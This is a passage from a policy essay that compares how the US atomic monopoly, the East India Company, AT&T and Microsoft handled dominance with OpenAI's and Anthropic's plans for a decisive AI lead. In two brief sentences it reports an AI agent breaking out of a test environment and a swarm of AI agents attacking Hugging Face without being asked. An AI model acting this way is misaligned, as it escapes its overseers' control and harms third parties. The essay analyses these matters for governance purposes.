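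The charge of failing to plan fits the period after 1946 better. Once the Soviet Union had refused, the US government had no second offer that might have interested Soviet leaders and no agreed idea of what the bombs should achieve before the monopoly ended. It expected the monopoly to last until the mid-1950s. Planning a fallback would not have required much foresight, since the consultants had written openly that the scheme might collapse.

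How much credit America deserves for restraint is harder to judge. Some of its leaders had moral objections to attacking the Soviet Union, but it also had plenty of selfish reasons not to. It had 13 bombs and poor maps, and a Soviet army faced its allies. Convergence Analysis describes the monopoly as at least the threat of a decisive strategic advantage. If such an advantage means being able and willing to stop everyone else's programme, America didn't have one. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do if it could disarm a rival with little difficulty or risk.

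### Where AI differs

Truman could offer to give up the bomb because his government owned all the country's atomic bombs and the factories that made them. Private companies own the leading American AI models and sell access to them around the world. A president who wanted to put these models under international control would first need the companies' agreement or a law to compel them, and the lead might end before the president got either.

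AI is also easier to copy. Baruch thought a country that seized a working atomic plant might need a year to make a bomb, whereas someone who stole an AI model could use it as soon as they had enough chips. Easy copying would simplify one part of the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme. An international body could give every member the same model at once instead of spending years building plants, though it could never be sure of getting the copies back.

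An AI developer would have much less time than the United States had. Acheson's committee first met in January 1946, and the UN commission voted at the end of December. That one failed negotiation would have used up nearly all of a 12-month lead. A three-month lead, like the one the best public models now have over Kimi K3.1 Pro, would have run out before Baruch gave his speech.

Verification would probably also be harder for AI. Atomic bombs need uranium, so the consultants could propose a monopoly on that one metal and treat any unauthorised mine as a warning sign. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but thousands of businesses use them lawfully. To get a similar warning, governments would have to forbid some recognisable activity, such as training a model above a certain size, and keep lowering the limit as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. The consultants also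 expected to have to move their line between safe and dangerous work, but they could count on uranium remaining essential.

Finally, losing its monopoly in 1949 did not leave the United States helpless, because, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back. But they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. A government that agreed with them would be much more afraid of a rival catching up, and might be less patient than Truman was.

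## What companies did after winning: the East India Company, AT&T and Microsoft

Unlike Truman's administration, a company that wins has to settle its relations with its own government as well as with its rivals. Three companies handled this differently. The East India Company conquered a province without deciding how to govern it. AT&T offered to accept regulation before it had finished beating its competitors. Microsoft dominated personal computing for years but took little interest in politics until the government was about to sue it.

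### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company, a London trading firm founded in 1600, kept soldiers to protect its warehouses in India. In 1756 the Nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured its settlement at Calcutta. The Company's forces under Robert Clive defeated him at Plassey in June 1757, with about 3,000 troops against some 50,000. They won largely because one of the Nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold back his troops.

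Before the battle, the Company had signed a treaty with Mir Jafar under which he would become Nawab, the French would lose their trading posts in Bengal, and the Company would receive 10 million rupees. The Company had decided what to do about its main rival and how much to take, but it had assumed that Mir Jafar would govern. He soon fell behind with his payments. In 1760 the Company replaced him with Mir Qasim, who objected to its officials trading on their own account without paying duties. That dispute led to war, and in 1763 the Company put Mir Jafar back. It had installed a ruler three times in six years. Downes found similar instability elsewhere when outsiders replaced a leader but changed little else.

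Clive saw part of the problem early. In January 1759 he wrote to William Pitt, the minister running Britain's war with France, that the territory might be too large for a trading company, and suggested that the government take it over. According to Clive's agent, Pitt replied that neither the Company nor the Crown was fit to have Bengal's revenue, because so much money would endanger British liberties. His worry was reasonable, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* raises the same one about AI, citing the Company. But Pitt had no third candidate, so the Company kept control by default.

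In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. In return, the Company promised the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year and the Nawab 5.3 million, according to *The Early Administrative Structure; The Regulating Act (1773)* (2020). The Nawab stayed formally responsible for policing and criminal justice, but he had no power because the Company now had both the money and the army. The Company denied being the ruler, so Bengalis with a complaint had no one to appeal to who both held power and accepted responsibility for governing.

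Clive expected the taxes to bring in £4 million a year and leave £1.65 million after expenses. Shareholders voted themselves larger dividends, and from 1767 the British government took £400,000 a year. But the forecast was badly wrong, and Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* describes the revenue as grossly inadequate to cover the Company's costs in the provinces.

The Bengal famine that began in 1769 killed as many as ten million people, a third of the population, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Some historians think the number was much lower. The Portal attributes the famine to drought, bad harvests, and British economic and administrative policies. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported that the Company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, and admitted that it had done so by force. A firm with shareholders and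 a fixed right to revenue could be expected to act this way, and nobody in Bengal had the authority to stop the Company.

Accounts of the famine started a debate in Europe about British rule, and *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, treats the famine as a turning point in how Britain administered India. But Parliament acted only after the Company couldn't pay its debts in 1772 and asked the government for help. The government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general, a council of four and a supreme court in Calcutta. The Act also required the Company's directors to show ministers their correspondence about Bengal.

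The new system worked badly. Hastings, the governor-general, had one vote on the council, and three of the four councillors opposed him, so for two years he couldn't control his own government. The court and the council fought over jurisdiction. Letters took about six months to reach London, which made it hard to settle these quarrels from there. In 1784 Parliament tried again and created a Board of Control, whose members were ministers and could overrule the directors on political and military matters. The Company kept its trade and the right to appoint officials.

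Effective outside control therefore arrived 27 years after Plassey and 19 years after the diwani. The Company kept governing under supervision until 1858, when the Crown took over after a huge rebellion. Its officials and shareholders had made fortunes, and Clive alone took more than £200,000 from the victory at Plassey. The reforms made the Company answer to ministers in London but gave Bengalis no vote on who ruled them.

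### AT&T: an offer to accept regulation

AT&T ran the Bell System, the telephone network built on Alexander Graham Bell's patents. After the patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and by 1907 they had nearly half of America's six million telephones. Rival networks in the same town usually didn't connect, so a shop that wanted to reach every customer needed two telephones.

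Customers complained about this, but they got much more for their money. In Indianapolis, a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 subscribers. After a second company arrived, a business could subscribe to both networks for $94 and reach 21,000 (Mueller 1997, *Universal Service*). Customers could also punish a company that treated them badly. In 1911 most of the shopkeepers in Paducah, Kentucky, gave up their Bell telephones after a price rise, and Bell lost 700 subscribers in two months.

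Theodore Vail became president of AT&T for the second time in 1907 and began using its annual reports to argue for "one system, one policy, universal service". Mueller shows that Vail used "universal service" to mean that everyone who had a telephone should be able to call everyone else, which is narrower than the usual meaning today, an affordable telephone for everyone. Vail thought only a single, centrally managed network could provide this. Since a monopoly would have no competitors to restrain it, he proposed that expert public commissions control its prices and service.

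Vail's conditions were that the commissions leave management to the managers, allow investors a fair return, and protect AT&T from competitors that served only the most profitable customers. In setting these terms, he answered several questions about what would follow a victory, and he published them while the outcome was still in doubt.

He was under pressure to do so. Between 1909 and 1913, 28 states either created regulatory commissions or gave their railroad commissions power over telephones, so AT&T would probably have faced regulation whatever Vail said. His offer was also a way of beating the independents. Mueller calls universal service "a deadly competitive weapon", because it gave the public a reason to want AT&T's rivals gone. AT&T could have let everyone call each other without a monopoly, by connecting its lines to its rivals' lines. B. E. Sunny, who ran Bell's Chicago company,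 proposed doing this in several cities in 1910. His superiors refused because they feared it would help the rival networks survive.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

By 1913 AT&T was in serious trouble over its purchases of other companies. The federal government was suing it over its conduct in the Pacific Northwest, and two influential congressmen were working on a bill to nationalise long-distance lines. On December 19 AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the attorney general a letter promising that the company would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independent companies use its long-distance lines.

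In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, written the same day, President Wilson praised AT&T for volunteering to adapt "to the conditions of competition". AT&T had committed to preserving the competition that Vail had spent six years trying to replace.

The promise about long-distance lines did very little to help independent companies. According to Mueller, it applied only to exchanges more than 50 miles apart, and 95% of calls covered shorter distances. An independent company had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay an extra ten cents a call, two or three times what state commissions usually allowed. Its customers could then call Bell subscribers, but Bell subscribers couldn't call them. Mueller found no sign that any sizeable independent used the arrangement.

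The ban on buying competitors mattered more, because AT&T still had direct competition in 1,234 communities. But the government soon relaxed it. *Monopoly Asserted*, from History of Computer Communications, reports that the attorney general decided in 1914 that local competitors could merge, and that from 1917 AT&T could buy a rival if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. The two sides could then trade territories until each had a local monopoly. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which allowed telephone mergers with federal approval, and by the middle of the decade competition had ended. AT&T later had 98% of the long-distance market, according to the title of Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*.

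Many people wanted AT&T to have a monopoly. Kentucky's constitution prohibited mergers of competing companies, and in 1917 the state's voters approved an exception for telephones with 63% of the vote. City councils and boards of trade elsewhere also asked for a single system. This is more direct evidence of legitimacy than most victors have had. However, Mueller adds that this support could disappear when a merger meant higher prices, which were one of the main reasons the companies wanted to merge.

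### How the telephone bargain worked out

Vail's bargain lasted for decades. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949, but the 1956 settlement left the company intact. The department sued again in 1974, and a second settlement broke up the Bell System on January 1, 1984. That was 77 years after Vail's offer and 63 years after the Willis-Graham Act.

AT&T considered the arrangement a great success. In a 1927 address to a meeting of state regulators (*Speech by Walter S. Gifford*), its president, Walter Gifford, called the physical results of "your regulation and our operation" impressive. By the time of the breakup, about 92% of American households had a telephone.

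Mueller gives competition much more of the credit. By 1920, before the monopoly was complete, nearly every American community had a telephone exchange or line, and 39% of farms had telephones (86% in Iowa). Competition had pushed Bell and its rivals to build in small towns that Bell had ignored while its patents protected it. But only 30% of all households had a telephone in 1920, and the South was far behind, so much of the expansion came later, under the monopoly. Rising incomes over the next sixty years must have helped too.

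People who wanted an alternative to AT&T lost the most. In 1912 a company applied to build a network in the Ohio village of New Washington. It offered lower prices and had the village government's support, but the state commission refused because it wanted one well-regulated company in each place. AT&T also stopped its customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines, until a federal ruling in 1968 opened the way for competing telephones and modems. Vail had told the public who would control prices, but he hadn't suggested any way to decide when the monopoly was no longer needed, and it took a federal lawsuit and about ten years to provide one.

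### Microsoft

Microsoft's early aim was to put a computer on every desk and in every home, running Microsoft software. By the early 1990s, its operating systems ran on more than 90% of personal computers with Intel-compatible chips. The slogan described this victory well but didn't mention what Microsoft would owe anyone afterwards.

Microsoft had plenty of warning that the government was interested in it. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating the company in 1990, and in 1994 Microsoft settled a Justice Department case by agreeing to change its contracts with computer makers. It still had almost no political operation. In 1995 it hired its first Washington lobbyist, who worked out of a suburban sales office. Its executives seem to have thought that good products were justification enough.

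That year they also noticed a threat from Netscape's web browser, which could run on many operating systems. If programmers wrote software for the browser, customers might stop caring whether they had Windows. Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on its own browser, gave it away, tied it to Windows and used its contracts to discourage computer makers and internet providers from promoting Netscape's. Netscape's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% by November 1997.

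The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Its chairman, Bill Gates, hurt the company's case in recorded testimony by quibbling over the meaning of words such as "concerned". In November 1999 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson issued findings of fact that Microsoft had monopoly power and had used it to harm competitors and consumers. He also found that Microsoft had studied charging $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 but chose $89, which the study identified as the price that would bring in the most revenue.

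In June 2000 Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft to split in two. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the breakup, partly because Jackson had given interviews about the case while hearing it. Microsoft and the Justice Department settled in November 2001, and a new judge approved most of the terms a year later. Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for promoting rival software, and it had to give other companies the technical information their programs needed to work with Windows. These restrictions lasted until 2011.

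Netscape's owners agreed to sell it in November 1998, six months after the lawsuit began, so the remedy came too late for the company at the centre of the case. Computer users did get a free browser and a common standard for software. Some people also think the lawsuit made Microsoft too cautious to try to crush Google a few years later, which is plausible but hard to test, because Microsoft might just have been slow to see what a search engine could become.

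### What the companies had settled in advance

The East India Company won Bengal at Plassey, and Microsoft had clearly won by the early 1990s. AT&T did not win until the 1920s, so Vail's statements from 1907 onwards count as advance planning.

| Question | East India Company | AT&T | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Mir Jafar in theory, Clive and his colleagues in practice | Managers, with commissions controlling prices | Managers |
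| By what authority? | A treaty with a ruler it had installed | State and federal law | Ordinary property rights |
| What about rivals? | Expel the French | Buy competitors, connect the rest | Outcompete them |
| How are gains shared? | A lump sum for the Company and gifts for its officials | A fair return for investors, regulated prices for customers | Whatever the market would pay |
| When does exceptional power end? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
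| What if the plan fails? | No answer | Full compensation for shareholders if the government took over | No answer |

Of the three companies, AT&T had the best answers, but even it didn't say when its power should end, and its plan for failure protected only its owners. The missing end date is understandable, because an executive who announced one for a monopoly would give investors a reason to sell before then. This suggests that someone outside the company has to set the date.

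Microsoft's answers were better than they look, because a software company can usually leave questions of authority to property and competition law. Microsoft's mistake was to underestimate that law. The East India Company had no such law to rely on in Bengal.

### Can the government still regulate the winner?

AT&T and Microsoft won markets. Neither had an army, and when judges gave them orders, they appealed or obeyed. AT&T remained much weaker than the state, however large its market share, and the American government could act quickly. In the summer of 1918 it put the whole telephone system under the Post Office about two weeks after Congress authorised the takeover, and gave it back a year later.

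In Bengal the Company had largely become the state. It commanded the soldiers, collected the taxes and chose the ruler, so no local court or assembly could discipline it. Parliament eventually could, because the Company still depended on Britain for a royal charter, the navy's protection and, in 1772, a loan. Its directors and most of its shareholders also lived under the jurisdiction of British courts.

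The loan suggests that Parliament got control partly by luck. If Clive's revenue forecast had been right, the Company would not have needed help, and ministers receiving £400,000 a year would have had a good reason to leave it alone. A government that comes to rely on an AI company's taxes or military systems might be similarly reluctant to interfere. But ministers were already demanding money from the Company in 1767, which shows that they thought they could give it orders, so a richer Company might only have delayed reform.

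An AI company would also depend on its government at first. It needs electricity, land, imported chips and courts that enforce its contracts, and its staff and data centres are within reach of the police. This gives the government more control than Parliament had over Bengal, which letters took six months to reach by sea. The East India Company becomes the better comparison only if the company's AI can replace what the state provides, for example by defending the data centres or running a supply chain abroad. A government worried about this would want to preserve some of those dependencies and notice when one was disappearing.

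Another difference is that AI may advance too quickly for the courts. The Microsoft case took 54 months from the lawsuit to the judge's approval of the settlement. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double 15 times in that time, growing about 33,000-fold. Nobody should expect the trend to last that long, but even a few doublings could make the product irrelevant before the court ruled. The government's takeover of AT&T in 1918 was much faster, but it relied on wartime powers and on the government already knowing which company it wanted to control.

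### How much three cases can show

Three cases picked for their differences can't establish how technology monopolies usually behave or whether planning helps them. The evidence from these three is also mixed. AT&T planned and the government eventually broke it up, whereas Microsoft hardly planned and stayed whole. AT&T's monopoly probably lasted because telephone users wanted a single network and regulators preferred dealing with one company, and both might have been true without Vail. His planning most likely changed the form of the monopoly, which had public commissions overseeing its prices from the start.

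The comparison also leaves out other famous winners, such as Standard Oil, whose breakup the Supreme Court upheld in 1911, and IBM, which the government sued in 1969 before dropping the case in 1982. A proper study would include every company that passed some threshold, such as 80% of a large market, and record what each had promised beforehand. Researchers would need to judge those promises without knowing how the companies turned out, because a vague slogan can look like foresight once a company has done well.

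Even a good study of that kind would mostly describe companies that their governments could control. Other chartered companies would be more informative than other technology firms about the more dangerous kind of victory, in which the government can't control the winner. The Dutch East India Company could wage war and make treaties, and it ruled territory in Asia until the Dutch state took over the company in the 1790s. The British South Africa Company governed Southern Rhodesia until 1923. Both needed a government's permission to begin, and neither could have designed a replacement for that government's navy.

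## What AI companies' plans contain

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about who should hold power once AI exceeds human ability, and they have done so while still competing, as Theodore Vail did when he published his terms for AT&T. Most of this writing concerns how fast to build AI and how to keep it safe. Both companies have written much less about what they would do with a decisive lead.

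### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The oldest of these commitments is the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

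The clause could give the leader more time. Suppose a project is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of everyone else. If it pauses for three months to fix a safety problem, OpenAI overtakes it. If OpenAI has stopped competing, the project can pause for almost eight months and stay ahead, with OpenAI's researchers helping to fix the problem.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-minded and how likely it was to succeed. The clause also works best when there is one clear leader, but in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on Epoch's index. Two companies with equal chances could each wait for the other to stop. Competition law might also hinder coordination. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

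In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles*, which doesn't contain the clause. The closest passage says that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. OpenAI is predicting this cooperation rather than promising it, and doesn't specify what would trigger it. It could also cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else.

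Altman doesn't mention the Charter in *Our principles*, so it is unclear whether the clause still applies. He does promise to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, so if the company has dropped the clause, it should say so and explain why. It may have a respectable reason, because in 2018 OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory that could have stopped competing without much disruption, and today it has customers who depend on it and investors who might sue.

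### Wide access and concentrated control

Altman describes two possible futures. In one, a handful of companies control superintelligence, and in the other, people hold power "in a decentralized way". OpenAI wants the second and hopes to reach it by giving general AI to as many people as possible.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman doesn't offer a third possibility, a market with many competing providers. If everyone gets AI from OpenAI, the company can call the result decentralised while remaining at its centre. Similarly, AT&T put a telephone in most American homes but for decades decided what customers could attach to the line.

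Altman also wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, but he doesn't say which decisions or who would vote. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a more specific policy agenda. The company asked Congress to require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models and watch for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Once that system was in place, federal law would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI also suggested that policymakers start thinking about international governance bodies, and about public wealth funds and tax changes to spread the gains from AI.

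If Congress agreed, the government would be much more likely to notice a large lead, but the agenda doesn't cover what the government should do after that. It also doesn't say how large a wealth fund would be or who would pay into it, and without those details nobody could hold OpenAI to the idea.

### A ceiling on superintelligence

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring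 progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

Such a ceiling could stop a lead from becoming decisive. A company three months ahead would reach the ceiling first and have to wait, and its nearest rival would catch up about three months later. When the ceiling rose, the first company to prove its safeguards would pull ahead again, but the rules would at least reward progress on safety.

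Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks this amounts to having no limits. That is accurate for now, though a little harsh, since OpenAI calls the proposal a starting point.

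Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This promise rules out one way for OpenAI to win, but it doesn't stop a company or government that hasn't made it, which is why OpenAI wants shared rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI has already held back once, pausing work on its strongest models "at a real competitive cost" after an AI agent broke out of a test environment in September.

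### Anthropic's coalition of democracies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more definite about how to deal with rival countries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition before such a gap opens.

Members of the coalition would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and spread the economic benefits of AI. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. It would "contain and outcompete" governments that remained committed to repression.

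Amodei's offer resembles Aschenbrenner's offer to China, but its conditions are stricter. Aschenbrenner would leave China's internal affairs alone if it gave up superintelligence. Amodei would also require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, which the Chinese government would probably see as a threat to its rule. Amodei's terms would be better for Chinese citizens, but Beijing is less likely to accept them.

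The plan also barely addresses power inside the coalition. If the United States gained a decisive lead over its allies as well as China, the allies would still be formally sovereign, but they would have no votes on how America used its AI and no keys to the system. Forethought's proposal for an international project is at least an attempt to address this problem by dividing control in advance.

Amodei has thought more about limits on governments at home. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, possibly through a judge or review panel with an off switch, and he would ban the weapons' use against Americans. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI as capable as the government's. These rules would help decide which orders machines must refuse, and would do so before an army depends on them. They would also limit what a president could do at home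 with a decisive lead, provided the courts kept control of the switch.

Amodei makes these recommendations to legislators, and Anthropic can't carry them out itself. The same is true of most of his ideas on sharing the gains. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he would consider a universal basic income funded by taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains. He says Anthropic will put substantial money behind its proposals on model testing and job losses, but Congress would still have to pass them.

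### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as one kind of check on companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes the Trust as an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

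*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees, with the fifth seat empty. Neil Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

If Anthropic gained a decisive lead and the trustees objected to how its managers were using it, the trustees' main remedy would be to replace directors. The new board could then dismiss the chief executive. That could work if the dispute lasted for weeks and the managers obeyed the board, but it would be much less useful if the managers had to decide overnight whether to disable a rival's systems.

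Vacancies can also weaken the Trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) reported in early October that the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty. The Trust therefore had three of six directors instead of a majority, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The rules may have changed when Anthropic went public, but the filing still describes the Trust's directors as a majority of "authorized" seats, which can include vacant ones.

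Others may be able to overrule the trustees, but the agreement that governs the Trust isn't public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a supermajority of stockholders as a check on the trustees, with the required supermajority growing as the technology becomes more powerful. Anthropic's seven founders now hold a special share of their own, with 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

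Some way to overrule the trustees is probably sensible, because they choose their own successors, and if nobody could remove them, five people might end up with final control of a decisive lead. Outsiders can't judge whether the balance is right without seeing the agreement. At best, the Trust can make the company's decisions more careful. It does little for legitimacy outside the company, because people in Brazil or China have no say over trustees whose decisions might affect them.

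According to Lichtenberg, the founders' special share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The founders would therefore lose their extra power if enough of them left, but this provision would not remove it if Anthropic became too powerful.

Anthropic has also set aside some of its gains. Lichtenberg reports that about 5% of the company belongs to a Public Benefit Fund and that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The founders own about 240 million shares each, or roughly 10% of the company between them, so the fund and the pledges together cover about 13%. Under the Windfall Clause, a company earning $5 trillion a year would give away just under a tenth of its profits. That share rises with profits, whereas Anthropic's percentages would stay about the same even if it came to dominate the world economy. The founders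 would also keep control, because their special share keeps its votes however much stock they donate.

### Anthropic's proposals to slow down

By September 2026, Amodei had decided that safety work couldn't keep up with AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

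Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as confirming that it won't take the other steps alone. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said that the evaluators had started work. It also set out principles for a law. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the most novel principle, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. The government could also block a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

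Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the wait. It has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

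Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated how much difference these delays would make:

| Measure | Estimated delay to dangerous or highly capable AI |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones |
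| One training run postponed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |

The six-week postponement has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. These figures are middle estimates from a model of future progress. Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain and thinks the last one is slightly too low. Even so, a company can delay its own schedule considerably without giving the world much extra time.

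Lifland's larger objection is that an American slowdown can't be enough without an international agreement. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

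Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why AI companies should set their own pace and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front. That is a good reason to let someone other than the leader write the rules, though it doesn't make the proposal insincere.

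Amodei accepts much of this. He wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test models. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says companies that follow the new law should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. OpenAI's June agenda would have federal law replace state laws on frontier safety, so the two companies disagree about whether states should also be able to restrain a company with a decisive lead.

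In July, Constantin reports, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signatories can't bind their employers, but they could refuse to work for a company that broke its promises. That threat gives them some leverage while AI companies still need researchers, but they will have less as AI takes over more of the research.

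A slowdown would also give the public more time to decide how to use AI, as Amodei hopes, but neither of his pacing essays assigns anyone to draft terms for a winner during that time. If nobody drafts them, a company could reach a decisive lead six months later than it otherwise would have and be no better prepared.

### What Anthropic did with a temporary lead

Anthropic has already had to act on a smaller lead in hacking abilities, which lasted about five months until a Chinese model matched Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic responded by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders.

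The restricted release was a small aftermath plan, and it was good in one respect. Anthropic used its lead to help defenders repair software flaws, and those repairs last even after attackers get an equally capable model. A company with a larger lead could likewise use it to develop vaccines or tools for verifying a treaty.

The weakness was that Anthropic's authority to choose whom to protect first came only from owning the model. The lead ended by itself, so nobody had to decide when the restrictions should stop. If the lead had lasted, Anthropic could have kept choosing whom to protect first.

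Neither company's proposals would fully solve this problem. The law Amodei outlined in June would let the government block a model that posed serious cyber or biological risks, but it wouldn't settle which banks or allies should get such a model early. OpenAI supports wider "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence without saying who should decide whom to trust.

### The plans against the six questions

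The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX's AI division may have answers of their own. "Not addressed" means not addressed in OpenAI's Charter, principles or June agenda, or in Amodei's June essay.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Democratic processes, not specified | Inside the company, a board with a majority elected by the Trust; among countries, each coalition member for itself |
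| By what authority? | Public consent, with no procedure for obtaining it | Company law and the laws of member countries |
| What about rivals? | Help a safety-minded leader (2018, current status unclear); agree on shared limits | Admit countries that meet the coalition's standards and contain repressive ones; agree on safety rules with other companies |
| How are gains shared? | Cheap, wide access; public wealth funds as a possibility | About 5% of the company in a fund, plus founders' pledges; taxes and income support as possibilities |
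| When does exceptional power end? | Not addressed | Not addressed for a decisive lead |
| What if the plan fails? | Work with others on serious safety problems before continuing; no fallback if a rival wins | Outcompete countries that stay outside the coalition; no fallback if one of them wins |

Anthropic's answers are more specific, but the comparison makes it look slightly better prepared than it is, because its most detailed answers about rivals and authority are advice to governments. If Anthropic pulled far ahead next year and no coalition existed, the only arrangements already in place would be its board, the Trust and the fund.

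Neither company sets an end date for a lead, and neither did the East India Company, AT&T or Microsoft. OpenAI's proposed ceiling would be the nearest substitute because it could make a lead temporary without requiring anyone to give up power voluntarily. The ceiling would first need a numerical limit and an inspector to check compliance.

### Which promises could anyone enforce?

Most of these commitments depend on the company that made them. A few have some legal force.

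| Commitment | Status | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause | Public promise, possibly abandoned | No enforcer named |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Proposal | Nobody yet |
| The Trust's power over Anthropic's board | Part of the company's legal structure | The trustees, through the courts if necessary |
| Anthropic's duty to balance profit with public benefit | Delaware law | Stockholders with a large enough holding |
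| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Voluntary, under way | Evaluators can report a breach but not stop it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary experiment | Nobody outside the company |

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is weaker than it sounds, because members of the public can't sue if they think Anthropic has got the balance wrong, and Delaware law gives directors wide discretion. Investors can sue over false statements in the company's filing, but if they won, they would normally get compensation, which wouldn't change how Anthropic used its AI.

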